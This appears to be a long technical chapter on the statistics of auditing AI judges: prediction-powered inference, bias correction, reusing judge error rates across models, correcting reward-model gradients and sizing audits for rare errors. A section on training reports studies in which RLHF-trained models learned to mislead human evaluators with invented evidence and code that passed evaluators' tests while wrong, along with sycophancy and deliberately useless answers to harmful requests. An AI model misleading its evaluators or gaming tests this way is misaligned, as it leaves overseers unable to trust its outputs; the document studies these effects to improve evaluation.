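These savings are modest partly because of how accurate the judge is relative to the model it grades. Dorner and colleagues prove that when the judge agrees with the truth no more often than the evaluated model is right, no unbiased method can improve the estimate more than doubling the number of gold labels would. The proof covers pass-or-fail labels, an audit sample drawn uniformly at random, and a judge that agrees with the truth at least half the time. It treats the judge as a black box, so a method that models how the judge's mistakes depend on the content of each output could exceed this limit.

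The limit comes from the uncertainty that remains once the judge has sorted the outputs. Suppose 6% of outputs are bad and the judge disagrees with the gold labels at least 6% of the time. The judge's verdicts split the pool into a passed group and a flagged group, each of which can still contain both good and bad outputs. A group with a bad share of q has variance q(1 − q). Either q or 1 − q is at least a half, so the variance is at least half the smaller of the two.

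The smaller factor is the error rate of someone who guesses the more common gold label for every output in the group. Over both groups, this is the lowest error rate anyone can reach when guessing gold labels from verdicts. Following the judge gives at least 6% errors, and guessing "good" every time gives exactly 6%, so the lowest rate is 6%. The larger factor is at least one half, so the remaining variance is at least 3%, compared with 5.64% before the split. At least 53% of the variance therefore remains, and one gold label used with the verdicts gives the same precision as at most 1.88 gold labels used alone.

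For any bad rate below a half, the same steps give a cap of twice the model's success rate, so the cap is never more than a factor of two. A judge reaches the cap by flagging every bad output and an equal number of good ones. A judge that passes everything has the same 94% agreement but saves no gold labels.

Judge labels replace even fewer gold labels when the judge shares the model's mistakes. Suppose the judge answers each yes-or-no question itself and passes the model if their answers match. If the model is right wherever the judge is right, then whenever the model is wrong, the judge gives the same wrong answer and passes it, so every bad output is a hidden error. Dorner and colleagues show that in this case, judge labels increase the effective number of gold labels by a factor of at most 1.125.

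They also measured the correlation on real benchmarks. For MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, they replaced the answer key with the answers of GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Llama 3 70B and graded several models against both keys. They used the correlation between the two sets of grades to calculate the largest factor by which the judge's labels could reduce the number of gold labels needed. This factor stayed below two, and often well below it, except when the strongest models of the time judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. For MT-Bench, which compares chatbots' open-ended answers to the same prompts, they treated human experts' choices as the truth and used GPT-4 as the judge. The factor came close to two for some models but never reached it.

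The judges date from 2023 and 2024, so the measured factors are weak evidence about current judges. However, the theorem depends only on how the judge compares with the model it judges. Dorner and colleagues found the same ceiling in many cases the theorem does not cover, for example when GPT-4 judged Llama 3 70B, a weaker model. When they split MMLU into its 57 subjects, the factor exceeded two in only six, even with Claude 3.5 Sonnet judging the weaker GPT-4.

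The limit does not apply when checking an answer is much easier than producing it. If a judge errs ε times as often as the model, where ε is at most one, the cap rises to 2/ε. In the running example, the judge is wrong on 1.4% of outputs and the model on 6%, so ε is 0.23 and the cap is about 8.6, well above the actual factor of four.

This advantage shrinks as the model improves. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay fixed, the judge is wrong more often than the model once the bad rate falls below about 0.27%, and the factor-two limit then applies. A developer whose model rarely fails needs a better judge to keep the same savings in gold labels.

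### No savings among the passed outputs

The savings so far concern the overall bad rate. To estimate hidden errors, the developer needs the share of bad outputs among those that passed, and every output in that group has the same cheap label, a "pass" from the judge. A constant has no covariance with anything, so the correlation rule gives no saving. In the whole pool, the squared correlation between the judge's verdict and being a hidden error is about 0.0006, so combining the verdicts with 1,000 random gold labels gives about the same precision as 1,001 gold labels alone.

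The judge's confidence on a graded scale or a second judge's verdict could vary among the passes. Dorner and colleagues tested a graded signal on MMLU, replacing a yes-or-no verdict with the probability that Llama 3.1 405B assigned to the evaluated model's answer. This consistently further reduced the number of gold labels needed to estimate overall accuracy. The total reduction was still less than twofold for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and slightly more than twofold for Llama 3 70B.

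Cheap labels replace fewer gold labels for hidden errors because hidden errors are rare. Suppose a second judge reviews the 950,000 passed outputs and flags 47,500 of them, including half of the 12,000 hidden errors. A flagged output is then ten times as likely to be bad as the average pass, but ρ² among the passes is only 0.055, so the second judge saves about 5% of the gold labels.

If the second judge flags only 10,000 passes and still catches 6,000 hidden errors, ρ² rises to 0.29, and one gold label gives as much precision as 1.4 would without the judge. False alarms also kept the saving small for the melanoma images, since most of the images the model scored highly were harmless. These figures assume that the developer draws the audit sample uniformly. Checking suspicious outputs at a higher rate can save far more, as a later section explains.

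### When gold labels are few

The correlation rule assumes that the developer knows the best weight λ, but PPI++ has to estimate it from the audit sample. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *No Free Lunch*, work out what this costs when the pool is very large. If the gold and cheap labels follow a joint Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, the variance of PPI++ relative to gold labels alone is

(n − (n − 2) × ρ²) / (n − 1)

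This ratio is below one only if the absolute value of the correlation exceeds 1/√(n − 2), which is 0.2 for 27 gold labels. Below that threshold, the developer would get a more precise estimate by ignoring the cheap labels.

With other kinds of data, an estimated λ also causes a slight bias, which Mani and colleagues remove by cross-fitting. The developer estimates λ on one half of the gold labels and the bad rate on the other half, then swaps the halves and averages the two bad-rate estimates. Because each half has only n/2 labels, the Gaussian threshold rises to 1/√(n/2 − 2), and a correlation of 0.2 exceeds it only with more than 54 gold labels.

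When labels are yes-or-no and one answer is rare, breaking even takes many more gold labels than the Gaussian rule implies. The judge in the running example has a correlation of 0.87 with the gold labels, so under that rule it would pass the cross-fitting threshold with about seven labels. Under the exact formula that Mani and colleagues derive for any distribution, it breaks even at about 70. Even then, each half of the sample contains only about two bad outputs, too few to estimate how closely the judge follows the gold labels.

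Plain PPI avoids this problem because its weight is always 1. With a judge this good, plain PPI's variance is about a quarter of the gold-only variance at any sample size. A developer with 30 gold labels and solid earlier evidence that the judge is good should therefore fix the weight in advance. Without that evidence, plain PPI can do much worse than the gold labels alone, as it did for the weak judge in the previous section.

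PPI++ adds little variance. When the cheap labels are unrelated to the gold ones, cross-fitting multiplies the variance by 1 + 2/(n − 2), an increase of 11% at 20 gold labels and 2% at 100. The more serious problem is that the interval can be too narrow. If the developer uses the same labels to choose λ and estimate the bad rate, the usual formula never gives a variance above the gold-only one, even when the true variance is larger. Mani and colleagues tested this on protein data with AlphaFold predictions, where the correlation was 0.81. With 20 gold labels, the intervals contained the true value only 87% of the time, less often than intervals from gold labels alone.

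Arawjo's package, evalstats, does not report PPI results with fewer than 15 human labels, and Arawjo recommends at least 30 for each condition in a comparison. The package also shrinks the estimated weight to keep results stable in small samples. Both minimums are reasonable for common outcomes such as ratings on a five-point scale, but in the running example, where the cheap and gold labels disagree on 1.4% of outputs, 30 gold labels would contain no disagreements about 65% of the time.

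### When the audit finds no disagreement

Suppose the judge improves until it raises no false alarms and hidden errors are only 0.1% of outputs. Out of a million outputs, it flags 50,000, all of them bad, and passes 1,000 other bad ones, so the true bad rate is 5.1%. A random audit of 500 outputs has a 61% chance (0.999^500) of containing none of the 1,000 hidden errors.

In those audits, every cheap label matches its gold label, so the estimated net bias and its estimated variance are both zero. The textbook PPI interval then reflects only the sampling variance of the cheap average. It runs from 4.96% to 5.04%, which excludes the true rate of 5.1%. The 95% interval therefore contains the true rate at most 39% of the time. Estimating λ doesn't help, because the perfect match in the sample makes the estimated weight almost exactly 1.

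The estimate of the overall bad rate is still good, since 5.0% is only a tenth of a point too low, and gold labels alone would have had a margin of about 1.9 points. But the same calculation gives a hidden error rate of zero with a margin of zero, even though the pool contains 1,000 hidden errors. A smaller pool can also conceal the problem. With 10,000 cheap labels, random variation in their average alone widens the interval for the overall bad rate to roughly 4.6% to 5.4%, which happens to include the true rate.

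Other variance formulas can fail in the same way. *Pro-Active Inference* (Wu, Nair and colleagues, 2026) studies audits that use earlier labels to choose which output to label next. Its variance estimate was sometimes too small when labels were limited, so the paper adds a correction that widens the interval. But the correction is a weighted sum of the squared prediction errors in the sample. If a pass-or-fail judge agrees with every gold label in the sample, every term is zero and the correction does not widen the interval.

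Arawjo warns that evalstats has no safeguard against this yet and suggests adding two invented items to the labeled set, one false alarm and one hidden error. The two items cancel in the estimated net bias but give it some variance. In the audit of 500, the interval becomes 5.0% plus or minus 0.55 points, which contains the true rate. With 30 labels and perfect agreement, the margin would be almost 9 points. A more principled solution is to use an exact interval for the count of hidden errors, because the interval's upper bound stays above zero.

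## Carrying a correction over to new models and into training

The 1,000 gold labels in the running example describe one model's outputs. Developers replace models often, and a new audit sample for each version costs as much as the first. A developer may therefore want to measure the judge's mistakes once and apply the same correction to every later model.

The net bias cannot carry over, because it depends on the share of outputs that are bad. If 12% of a new model's outputs were bad and the judge's error rates stayed the same, the net bias would be −2.2 points instead of −1.0. The Rogan-Gladen correction can carry over only if the judge has the same sensitivity and specificity on the new model's outputs as on the old one's.

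### What happens when the rates change

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, works out the error when they differ. Written for bad rates, the result is

error in the estimate = ( true bad rate × change in sensitivity + (1 − true bad rate) × change in false-alarm rate ) / J

The false-alarm rate is the share of good outputs that the judge marks as bad. Each change is the new model's value minus the old model's, and J is Youden's J on the old model's outputs.

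Suppose the new model makes subtler mistakes than the old one. Its true bad rate is 7%, and the judge catches only 60% of its bad outputs instead of 80%. The error in the corrected rate is 0.07 × (−0.20) / 0.80, or about −1.75 points, so the reused correction gives a bad rate of 5.2%. Because the old model's rate was 6%, the developer wrongly concludes that the new model is better, although its hidden error rate is 2.8%, up from 1.2% for the old model.

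Most outputs are good, so changes in the false-alarm rate affect the estimate far more than changes in the miss rate. A one-point rise in the false-alarm rate raises the estimated bad rate by about 1.2 points, while a one-point drop in sensitivity lowers it by less than 0.1 points. Both effects grow as the judge gets weaker, and are four times as large at a J of 0.20 as at 0.80.

If the estimates for two models use the same sensitivity and specificity, the estimated difference between the models is the difference between their flag rates divided by J. Because J is positive, the correction can widen this gap but cannot change which model looks better. If the raw verdicts rank the models wrongly, the corrected estimates do too, and the gap looks larger.

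PPI++ does not avoid this. Fiedler shows that if a developer applies one model's gold labels to another model's outputs, the weight λ must equal 1/J for the estimate to be unbiased, and at that weight PPI++ is the Rogan-Gladen formula.

### Two models in the wrong order

Fiedler first simulated comparisons between two models whose accuracy differed by five points. In one set of runs, the judge's J was 0.3 on one model and between 0 and 0.3 higher on the other. When J was the same for both, the gap in the raw verdicts was only 30% of the real gap. The shared correction's bias grew with the difference in J. At a difference of 0.3, the shared correction was more biased than the raw verdicts, and its 95% intervals contained the truth less often. In another set, J differed by only 0.05, but the shared correction's intervals still missed the truth too often at moderate values of J. PPI++ with gold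 labels from each model kept close to 95% coverage throughout.

In the test on real data, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B answered 717 biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. Two AI judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, read each model's reasoning without its final answer and decided whether it led to the correct option. The answer key supplied the gold labels. Fiedler used a random third of the questions to measure the judges' error rates and the rest for the comparison. In the shared design, only Qwen's answers had gold labels, as if Qwen were the current model and Gemma a challenger with no labeling budget.

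Both judges were much worse at grading Gemma's answers than Qwen's. With Mistral Large as the judge, J was 0.09 (95% interval −0.06 to 0.25) on Gemma's answers and 0.38 (0.28 to 0.49) on Qwen's. With Gemma 4 31B as the judge, J was 0.18 (0.03 to 0.34) and 0.53 (0.42 to 0.64). The main cause was false alarms. Both judges marked about a quarter of Gemma's correct answers wrong, but no more than 3% of Qwen's.

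The table shows Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's, in percentage points, with 95% intervals.

| Method | Mistral Large as judge | Gemma 4 31B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Answer key | +4.8 | +4.8 |
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −11.5 (−16.5 to −6.3) |
| Rogan-Gladen, rates from Qwen only | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate rates | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | −6.6 (−64.1 to +34.6) |
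| PPI++, gold labels from both models | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) | +13.7 (+4.2 to +22.4) |

Gemma was the better model, but the raw verdicts put it well behind, and the shared correction multiplied that error by 1/J. With Mistral Large, the corrected estimate of Gemma's accuracy was 24%, when the true figure was 77%. The error formula accounts for 46 points of that 52-point gap. Measuring separate rates for Gemma removed the false confidence, but J was so close to zero that the intervals were too wide to use.

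PPI++ used the same number of gold labels as the shared design, split between the two models, and ranked the models correctly. Its estimates were still about ten points too high, and doubling the labels didn't help. PPI++ relies mostly on the gold labels when the judges are this weak, and Fiedler split the questions at random only once, so an unusual third of the questions may explain part of the overshoot.

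### When reuse is reasonable

Fiedler recommends measuring J on each model's outputs and reporting the difference with its interval. This check would have revealed the problem in biology, where the intervals for the difference lay far from zero, but not in mathematics. There, Mistral Large had a J of 0.40 on Gemma's answers and 0.52 on Qwen's, and the interval for the difference ran from −0.25 to +0.02. Gemma and Qwen differed in accuracy by only 0.3 points, yet the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero. About 430 gold labels per model were too few to rule out a harmful difference in J. Fiedler therefore treats an interval that contains zero as necessary but not sufficient for sharing a correction.

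The check also requires gold labels from the new model, which removes most of the saving from reuse. A developer who has those labels can use them directly in PPI++. Reuse makes more sense when the judge's J is high and several similar models have already shown nearly the same error rates under that judge.

Old error rates can also be used to set a range instead of a fixed value. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, estimate the bad rate and the judge's two error rates together, keeping the error rates within set limits. The limits can come from outside information, though in the paper's experiments they came from the gold labels. The method's mean squared error was up to about 9% lower than that of comparable methods, with the largest gains when gold labels were few. If the true rates lie outside the limits, the estimate is biased,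 so a developer who sets limits from an earlier model should make them wide.

### Training changes what raters miss

Another round of training also produces a new model, and that training may have used the cheap labels as its target. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* found that human evaluators made more mistakes after the model was trained, and it also measured their miss rate directly.

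The question-answering task used passages of about 5,000 tokens. The model, built on Llama 2 7B, chose between two answers and argued for its choice. One version was trained with a reward model that imitated careful human judgments of such arguments, and another with a reward model fitted to Chatbot Arena votes. For the programming task, the researchers trained a DeepSeek-Coder 7B model to pass the two simplest tests for each problem, because evaluators in a pilot study wrote only about two simple tests per program. The gold label required a program to pass all the tests, 34 on average.

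The researchers then paid 35 people from the freelance site Upwork and 10 engineering and computer science students to judge answers to 250 questions per task. The evaluators had three minutes per question or ten per program, earned more for correct verdicts, and did not know which version of the model they were judging.

| Task and training signal | Change in approval | Miss rate before | Miss rate after |
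|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model for the task | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, reward model from Chatbot Arena | +9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | +14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The model's actual correctness barely changed. The miss rates cover only questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so harder questions cannot explain the rise in miss rates. Reduced effort cannot explain it either, since the evaluators spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model. On the question-answering task, the trained model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less. Its wrong programs could pass every test the evaluators wrote, while wrong programs from before training typically failed the first test.

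When the researchers trained on the gold signal instead, correctness improved and the wrong outputs misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem, not reinforcement learning in general. The programming result is less surprising, because a reward based on two easy tests encourages such behavior. The Chatbot Arena result is more worrying, because developers commonly use that kind of feedback. Both results come from small models from 2023 and evaluators with little time, so the size of the effect may be different today.

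Later work does not settle how common this is. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) supports the concern, reporting that after RLHF, more than 80% of responses received the top rating, a 48% increase, while misleading language became more frequent. On questions about political neutrality, weasel words rose by about 9.8% and empty rhetoric by 6.1%. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) finds that sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user who is wrong, fell about tenfold when Meta updated the training of Llama 3.1 70B to make Llama 3.3, but grew 3.6 times when further training turned Mistral 7B into Zephyr.

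*Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025) studied models that respond to harmful requests with deliberately useless answers. Preference training did not significantly increase this faking (p = 0.44), but the comparison used six public checkpoints and could have detected only a large effect. These three results concern what models write, not how often people miss errors, so they are indirect evidence about the 2024 finding.

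So a developer can't assume that a miss rate measured before training still holds afterward. Suppose training leaves the true bad rate at 6% but raises the judge's miss rate from 20% to 40%, an increase similar to those in the table. The judge now flags 3.8% of outputs, and correcting that figure with the old sensitivity and specificity gives an estimated bad rate of 4.5%. The bad rate appears to have fallen by a quarter, but it hasn't changed, and hidden errors have doubled to 2.4% of outputs. The developer can detect this only with gold labels on outputs from the trained model.

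### Right on average, wrong by group

Training can also exploit a judge whose bad rate is exactly right at the start. Suppose half of a model's outputs are plain and half polished, and the judge is too harsh on the plain ones and too lenient on the polished ones.

| | True bad rate | Judge's bad rate |
|---|---|---|
| Plain outputs | 8% | 12% |
| Polished outputs | 12% | 8% |
| All outputs, half polished | 10% | 10% |
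| All outputs, 90% polished | 11.6% | 8.4% |

At first, the judge's errors cancel, so the net bias is zero and PPI has no bias to correct. But training rewards each output individually. The judge passes 92% of polished outputs and 88% of plain ones, so polished outputs get more reward on average, even though they are more often bad. Once 90% of the model's outputs are polished, the judge's pass rate has risen by 1.6 points, while the true bad rate has also risen by 1.6 points.

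The same kind of cancellation occurs in real evaluations. Fiedler also compared Gemma and Qwen on law questions, where the judge, Mistral Large, had a J of only 0.14 for one model and 0.18 for the other. Gemma led by 2.5 points in the judge's raw verdicts, close to the true lead of 2.6, because the judge overrated both models by nearly the same amount, so a developer who saw only the comparison would have had no reason to doubt it.

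The remedy is to compare the judge's labels with the experts' gold labels within each group. In a random sample of 1,000 outputs, about 500 are polished. The experts would fail about 60 of these and the judge about 40. If the judge makes no other mistakes on polished outputs, that gap of 20 is more than four standard errors. If the judge were lenient on only 2% of outputs, the sample would contain about 20 of them, and the standard error would be larger than the gap.

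Dividing outputs into groups can also make the overall estimate more precise. Shen and colleagues split outputs by the judge's confidence and estimated error rates for each group. Their method's mean squared error was up to about 30% lower than the best competing method's.

### Correcting the reward model

The developer in the example knew to look for polish, but correcting the training signal can fix errors of this kind without anyone having to identify the group.

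A reward model gives each answer a score, and the difference between two scores determines the probability that raters prefer the first answer to the second. Training adjusts the model's parameters to make the predicted probabilities match the raters' choices. For each pair of answers, the gradient, which determines the direction and size of the adjustment, is

(predicted probability − label) × effect of each parameter on the score difference

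The label is 1 if the rater preferred the first answer and 0 otherwise. Replacing a gold label with a cheap one changes nothing else, so the error in the gradient is the gap between the two labels multiplied by the effect of each parameter. If a parameter responds to polish, a judge who overrates polished answers pushes that parameter up, and the errors on plain answers do not cancel this.

Angelopoulos and colleagues define PPI's correction as exactly this error in the gradient, averaged over the gold-labeled sample. The correction to an average is the special case with a single parameter and a squared loss. In training, the developer computes the gradient from many cheap labels. On the pairs that also have gold labels, the developer computes it with both kinds of label and subtracts the average difference:

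corrected gradient = cheap gradient over the pool − average of (cheap gradient − gold gradient) over the gold-labeled pairs

This gradient is unbiased if the gold-labeled pairs are a random sample of the pairs that the cheap labels cover. The reward model must also be able to tell the groups apart, because it cannot learn to stop rewarding polish if it has no way of representing it.

*ABC-Align* (Frankel, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) shows that the correlation rule for averages also limits this method. The variance of an unbiased corrected gradient cannot fall below 1 − ρ² times the variance from gold labels alone, however many cheap labels the developer adds. Here ρ is the correlation between the gradients from cheap labels and those from gold labels. With few gold labels, the training signal is noisy.

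Their solution is to apply only part of the correction. The best fraction is

B² / (B² + V)

where B is the bias of the cheap gradient and V is the lowest variance that an unbiased correction can achieve. Applied to the bad rate in the running example, where the net bias is −1 point, the formula recommends 88% of the correction with 1,000 gold labels and only 18% with 30. With 30 labels, the typical error falls from 2.1 points under the full correction to 0.9.

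The drawback is that 82% of the judge's bias remains. Random noise averages out over many training steps if each step uses fresh gold labels, but the remaining bias pushes the model in the same direction at every step. The developer must also estimate the bias from the same few labels, and with 30 labels the uncertainty is twice as large as the bias. Frankel and colleagues acknowledge the persistent bias and describe a variant that removes it over the course of training.

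One experiment used a separate model for each combination of weights on the gradients from gold and cheap labels. When the cheap labels were accurate, the best results came from relying almost entirely on them. When they were biased, intermediate weights worked best. The unbiased methods were not the best in either case, and the automatic method for choosing the weights ended near the best combination in both. The largest models in the experiments had three billion parameters, so the results provide little evidence about frontier systems.

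Other researchers have added similar corrections to direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. *DeDPO* (2026) applies one to image generators and reports that training on a small set of human labels and many corrected synthetic ones matched or beat training on fully human-labeled data. This is encouraging for labeling costs, but the target was human preference. This kind of correction removes the difference between an AI judge and the human raters, so any errors that fool the raters remain in the corrected labels.

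The gold-labeled answers may also come from an older model than the cheaply labeled ones. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) adjusts for this by weighting each human-labeled pair. If the newer source is three times as likely as the older one to write the first answer and twice as likely to write the second, the pair counts six times. The weights help only with kinds of answers that the older source sometimes wrote. If training has taught a model a new way of making bad work look good, the old pairs contain no examples of it to weight up.

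In reinforcement learning, the model's answers change at every step, so Frankel and colleagues score some of its newest answers with both the trusted source and the cheap one. This keeps the correction current as the model changes, but the developer has to pay for gold labels throughout training.

### Recalibrating a judge group by group

A developer can instead correct the judge before using its verdicts. *A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026) does this for judges that choose between two answers and state their confidence. A judge is calibrated if, for example, people agree with 70% of the choices it makes with 70% confidence. The method, CaLLM, requires this to hold within many groups of comparisons at once, such as those in which one answer is longer or comes from the judge's own family of models.

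CaLLM takes the judge's confidence, a numerical summary of how the two answers differ, and human choices for a set of comparisons. It searches for groups where the confidence is too high or too low and adjusts it there, without a list of groups in advance. The tests used Muse Glimmer, an open-weight model from Meta, as the judge on five datasets with between 709 and about 74,000 comparisons. CaLLM reduced the worst group error by a median of about 64% for bias toward an answer's position, 60% for length and 46% for model family, compared with at most 36%, 22% and 31% for existing methods. The judge's accuracy also rose by about 4.6 points on average. Giving CaLLM information about which comparisons involved a longer answer reduced the remaining length bias by about a third.

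These gains came with far more human labels than a small audit provides. On the largest dataset, CaLLM learned from about 59,000 labeled comparisons, and its remaining position error was 2.8%. On the smallest, it had fewer than 600, the error was 13.4%, and its accuracy was no better than that of the best existing method. Some of the labels were users' votes, which would count as cheap labels, not gold ones, in an audit for correctness.

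The guarantee weakens for rare groups. For a named group, the limit on the remaining bias grows roughly with one over the square root of the group's share, so a group one hundredth the size has a limit ten times as loose. The guarantee does not cover groups that can't be identified from CaLLM's inputs. The paper proves that a judge can be perfectly calibrated with respect to all of those inputs and still be off by up to 50 points within a small group.

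The tests also measured CaLLM only on held-out comparisons from the same datasets and did not use it as a training reward. A model trained against the recalibrated judge will produce new kinds of answers, and the developer needs gold labels on those answers to check whether the adjustments are still accurate.

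## How many checks it takes to see a rare error

Developers need gold labels on fresh outputs for each new model and each round of training. How many they need depends on what they want to learn. Suppose one output in a thousand is a hidden error, and a developer checks outputs by drawing them at random from the whole pool and gold-labeling them. About 3,000 checks give a 95% chance of finding at least one error. A developer who doesn't know the rate and finds no errors in 3,000 checks can conclude, with 95% confidence, that it is below about 0.1%. Measuring a rate of one in a thousand to within a tenth of its value takes about 100,000 checks.

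### Finding at least one

If a share r of outputs are hidden errors, a single random check misses them with probability 1 − r. When the pool is much larger than the sample, the checks are practically independent, so the chance that n checks all come up clean is

(1 − r)^n

At a rate of 1%, 100 checks find nothing 37% of the time. To have a 95% chance of at least one hit, the developer sets this expression to 0.05 and solves for n:

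n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − r)

The table rounds the results up to whole checks. The last column assumes half an hour of a specialist's time per check.

| Hidden error rate | Checks for a 50% chance of a hit | For 95% | For 99% | Specialist time for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69 | 299 | 459 | 150 hours |
| 0.1% | 693 | 2,995 | 4,603 | 9 months |
| 0.01% | 6,932 | 29,956 | 46,050 | 7.5 years |

For small rates, ln(1 − r) is almost exactly −r, so an error that is ten times rarer takes about ten times as many checks. Raising the confidence from 95% to 99% takes only about 50% more. In the running example, where 1.2% of outputs are hidden errors, 249 checks give a 95% chance of finding at least one.

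The rate r in the formula is the error rate in the outputs the developer samples, which may differ from the rate in use. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026) applies the formula to game rules that a language model has written as a program. A test plays the game at random N times and compares the program with the real rules. It misses a mistake in one rare rule with probability (1 − r)^N, where r is how often random play triggers that rule. Skilled players may trigger it far more often, and a planner that relies on the faulty program steers toward situations the test never covered. A developer should therefore sample from the outputs that users receive, not from a convenient set of test inputs.

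### What a clean audit rules out

The same expression gives a bound on the rate after an audit finds nothing. If the rate were r, n clean checks in a row would happen with probability (1 − r)^n. A developer who has seen n clean checks can reject every rate that makes this probability smaller than 5%. The highest rate left is

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996. James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand presented this "rule of three" to doctors in 1983. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) urged surgeons to remember the rule whenever someone reports a complication rate of zero, and recommended it for samples above 30. With 30 clean checks, the rule gives 10% and the exact formula gives 9.5%. With 10, the rule gives 30% and the exact formula gives 26%.

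After 500 checks that find no errors, the upper bound on the error rate is 0.6%, so a pool of a million outputs could still contain 6,000 hidden errors. In the earlier audit of 500 outputs, the textbook formula gave a margin of zero, but the true rate was 0.1%, which is below this bound.

When an audit does find errors, the bound comes from the exact method used earlier for a count of 12. Charles Clopper and Egon Pearson proposed this method in 1934.

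| Hidden errors found | Upper bound after n checks | After 500 checks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 0.60% |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 0.95% |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 1.25% |
| 5 | 10.5/n | 2.1% |

These are one-sided bounds, which put the whole 5% risk on the side of underestimating the rate. The usual two-sided interval splits the risk evenly between underestimating and overestimating, and its upper end after an audit that finds no errors is 3.7/n, or 0.74% for 500 checks.

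An upper bound is a poor substitute for an estimate. Suppose an audit finds no hidden errors in 500 checks of one model and 20 in 5,000 checks of another. Their upper bounds are 0.60% and 0.58%, so a developer who ranks models by upper bound would pick the second, even though its rate is probably around 0.4% and the first model's is probably lower. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that conservative bounds can lead to worse results when people use them in later decisions. It recommends a Bayesian analysis that starts from what is already known about the rate.

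Supposedly neutral priors can give different estimates. After 500 clean checks, a prior that treats all rates as equally likely gives an expected rate of 0.2%, while the Jeffreys prior, another standard choice, gives 0.1%. An informative prior would usually come from audits of earlier models, and it may not fit a new model because training can change how many errors the judge misses. A developer can still use such a prior to choose between models and report the exact bound to anyone who doesn't share that prior.

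The figure of 2,995 checks applies both to finding an error at a rate of 0.1% and to ruling that rate out, but ruling it out requires every check to be clean. If the true rate is 0.05%, half the limit, only 22% of such audits are clean. For an 80% chance of showing that this model is below the limit, the developer needs about 19,400 checks, which can include up to 12 hidden errors.

*Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (Tan, 2026) applies the same bound to an automatic gate that admits some AI-made engineering work and sends the rest elsewhere. Only checks on admitted work count. If the gate admits half of the items and the developer samples from all of them, getting 299 admitted items takes a sample of about 600. The bound applies to one version of the AI system and one kind of work. It also assumes that the developer fixed the gate in advance, so a developer who uses the same checks to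 pick the gate's threshold can't use this formula.

### Measuring the rate

Finding an error doesn't reveal how common it is. The standard error of an estimated rate, as a fraction of the rate itself, is

√( (1 − r) / (n × r) )

A relative standard error of one tenth requires n = 100 × (1 − r)/r checks, where r is the error rate. At a rate of 0.1%, that is 99,900 checks, or about 25 years of a specialist's time. A sample of that size contains about 100 hidden errors, and that count typically varies by about 10 from one sample to the next. The precision depends on the number of errors in the sample, so a rare error needs many checks.

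One standard error is a loose target, since about a third of estimates miss by more. Requiring 95% of estimates to fall within a tenth of the true rate takes almost four times as many checks. For a fixed pool of a million outputs, the finite population correction lowers the earlier figure of 99,900 checks to about 91,000. At an error rate of 0.01%, the pool contains only 100 errors, and the developer would have to check half the pool.

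Few decisions need this much precision. If the hidden error rate is 0.1%, a developer would expect to find four errors in 4,000 checks. Finding four gives a two-sided 95% interval of roughly 0.03% to 0.26%, which is narrow enough to distinguish a rate of 0.1% from a rate of 1%.

### How many errors happen before an audit catches one

A deployed model keeps producing outputs, and the developer may care more about how many hidden errors reach users than about the rate. Suppose the developer audits a random share q of all outputs. Each hidden error escapes the audit with probability 1 − q, so the chance that m hidden errors all escape is (1 − q)^m. It falls to 5% when

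m = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − q) ≈ 3/q

If the model produces a million outputs a week and the developer checks 100 of them, the fraction checked, q, is one in ten thousand. About 30,000 hidden errors then occur before there is a 95% chance that a specialist has checked one. That number doesn't depend on the error rate, which only determines how long it takes for that many errors to occur.

| Hidden error rate | Hidden errors per week | Weeks until a 95% chance of having checked one |
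|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 3 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 30 |
| 0.01% | 100 | 300 |

The rule of three gives the same number. After a year of 5,200 checks with no errors found, the developer has an upper bound of 0.058% on the error rate. At that rate, 52 million outputs would contain about 30,000 hidden errors.

The calculation assumes that every hidden error is equally likely to be checked and that specialists recognize every error they check. If they missed half of them, the figure would be 60,000 checks. Errors concentrated in types of input that the audit rarely samples can go undetected for much longer.

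If each hidden error costs $10 to fix, the developer would lose up to about $300,000 before an audit probably caught the problem, so a small audit is a reasonable safeguard. To reduce the number of errors before probable detection from 30,000 to 100, the developer would have to check almost 3% of outputs. That is 29,500 checks a week, or full-time work for about 370 specialists.

Random auditing offers almost no protection against an error that could kill someone or destroy something irreplaceable. If q is one in ten thousand, the first such error has a 0.01% chance of being selected, and the check prevents harm only if it happens before the output is used. The developer therefore has to check every output that could do this kind of damage, or stop the system from producing such outputs. Tan cites Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby's suggestion that where engineers can't give strong assurance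 for a component, the design around it should compensate. For example, a simpler and better-tested program might check each action as it happens, or a second system of a different kind might act as a backup. Random audits remain useful in such a design for finding less serious errors.

### Looking at the results every week

The bounds above apply when the developer chooses the sample size in advance and looks at the results once. In practice, developers look at audit results as they come in, and each extra look makes it more likely that chance alone will trigger a warning when nothing has changed.

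Suppose the hidden error rate stays at 1.2%, the developer checks 100 outputs a week, and four or more hidden errors in a week trigger a warning. Chance alone triggers a warning in 3.3% of weeks, which makes each warning seem significant. Over a year, the chance of at least one false warning is 82%.

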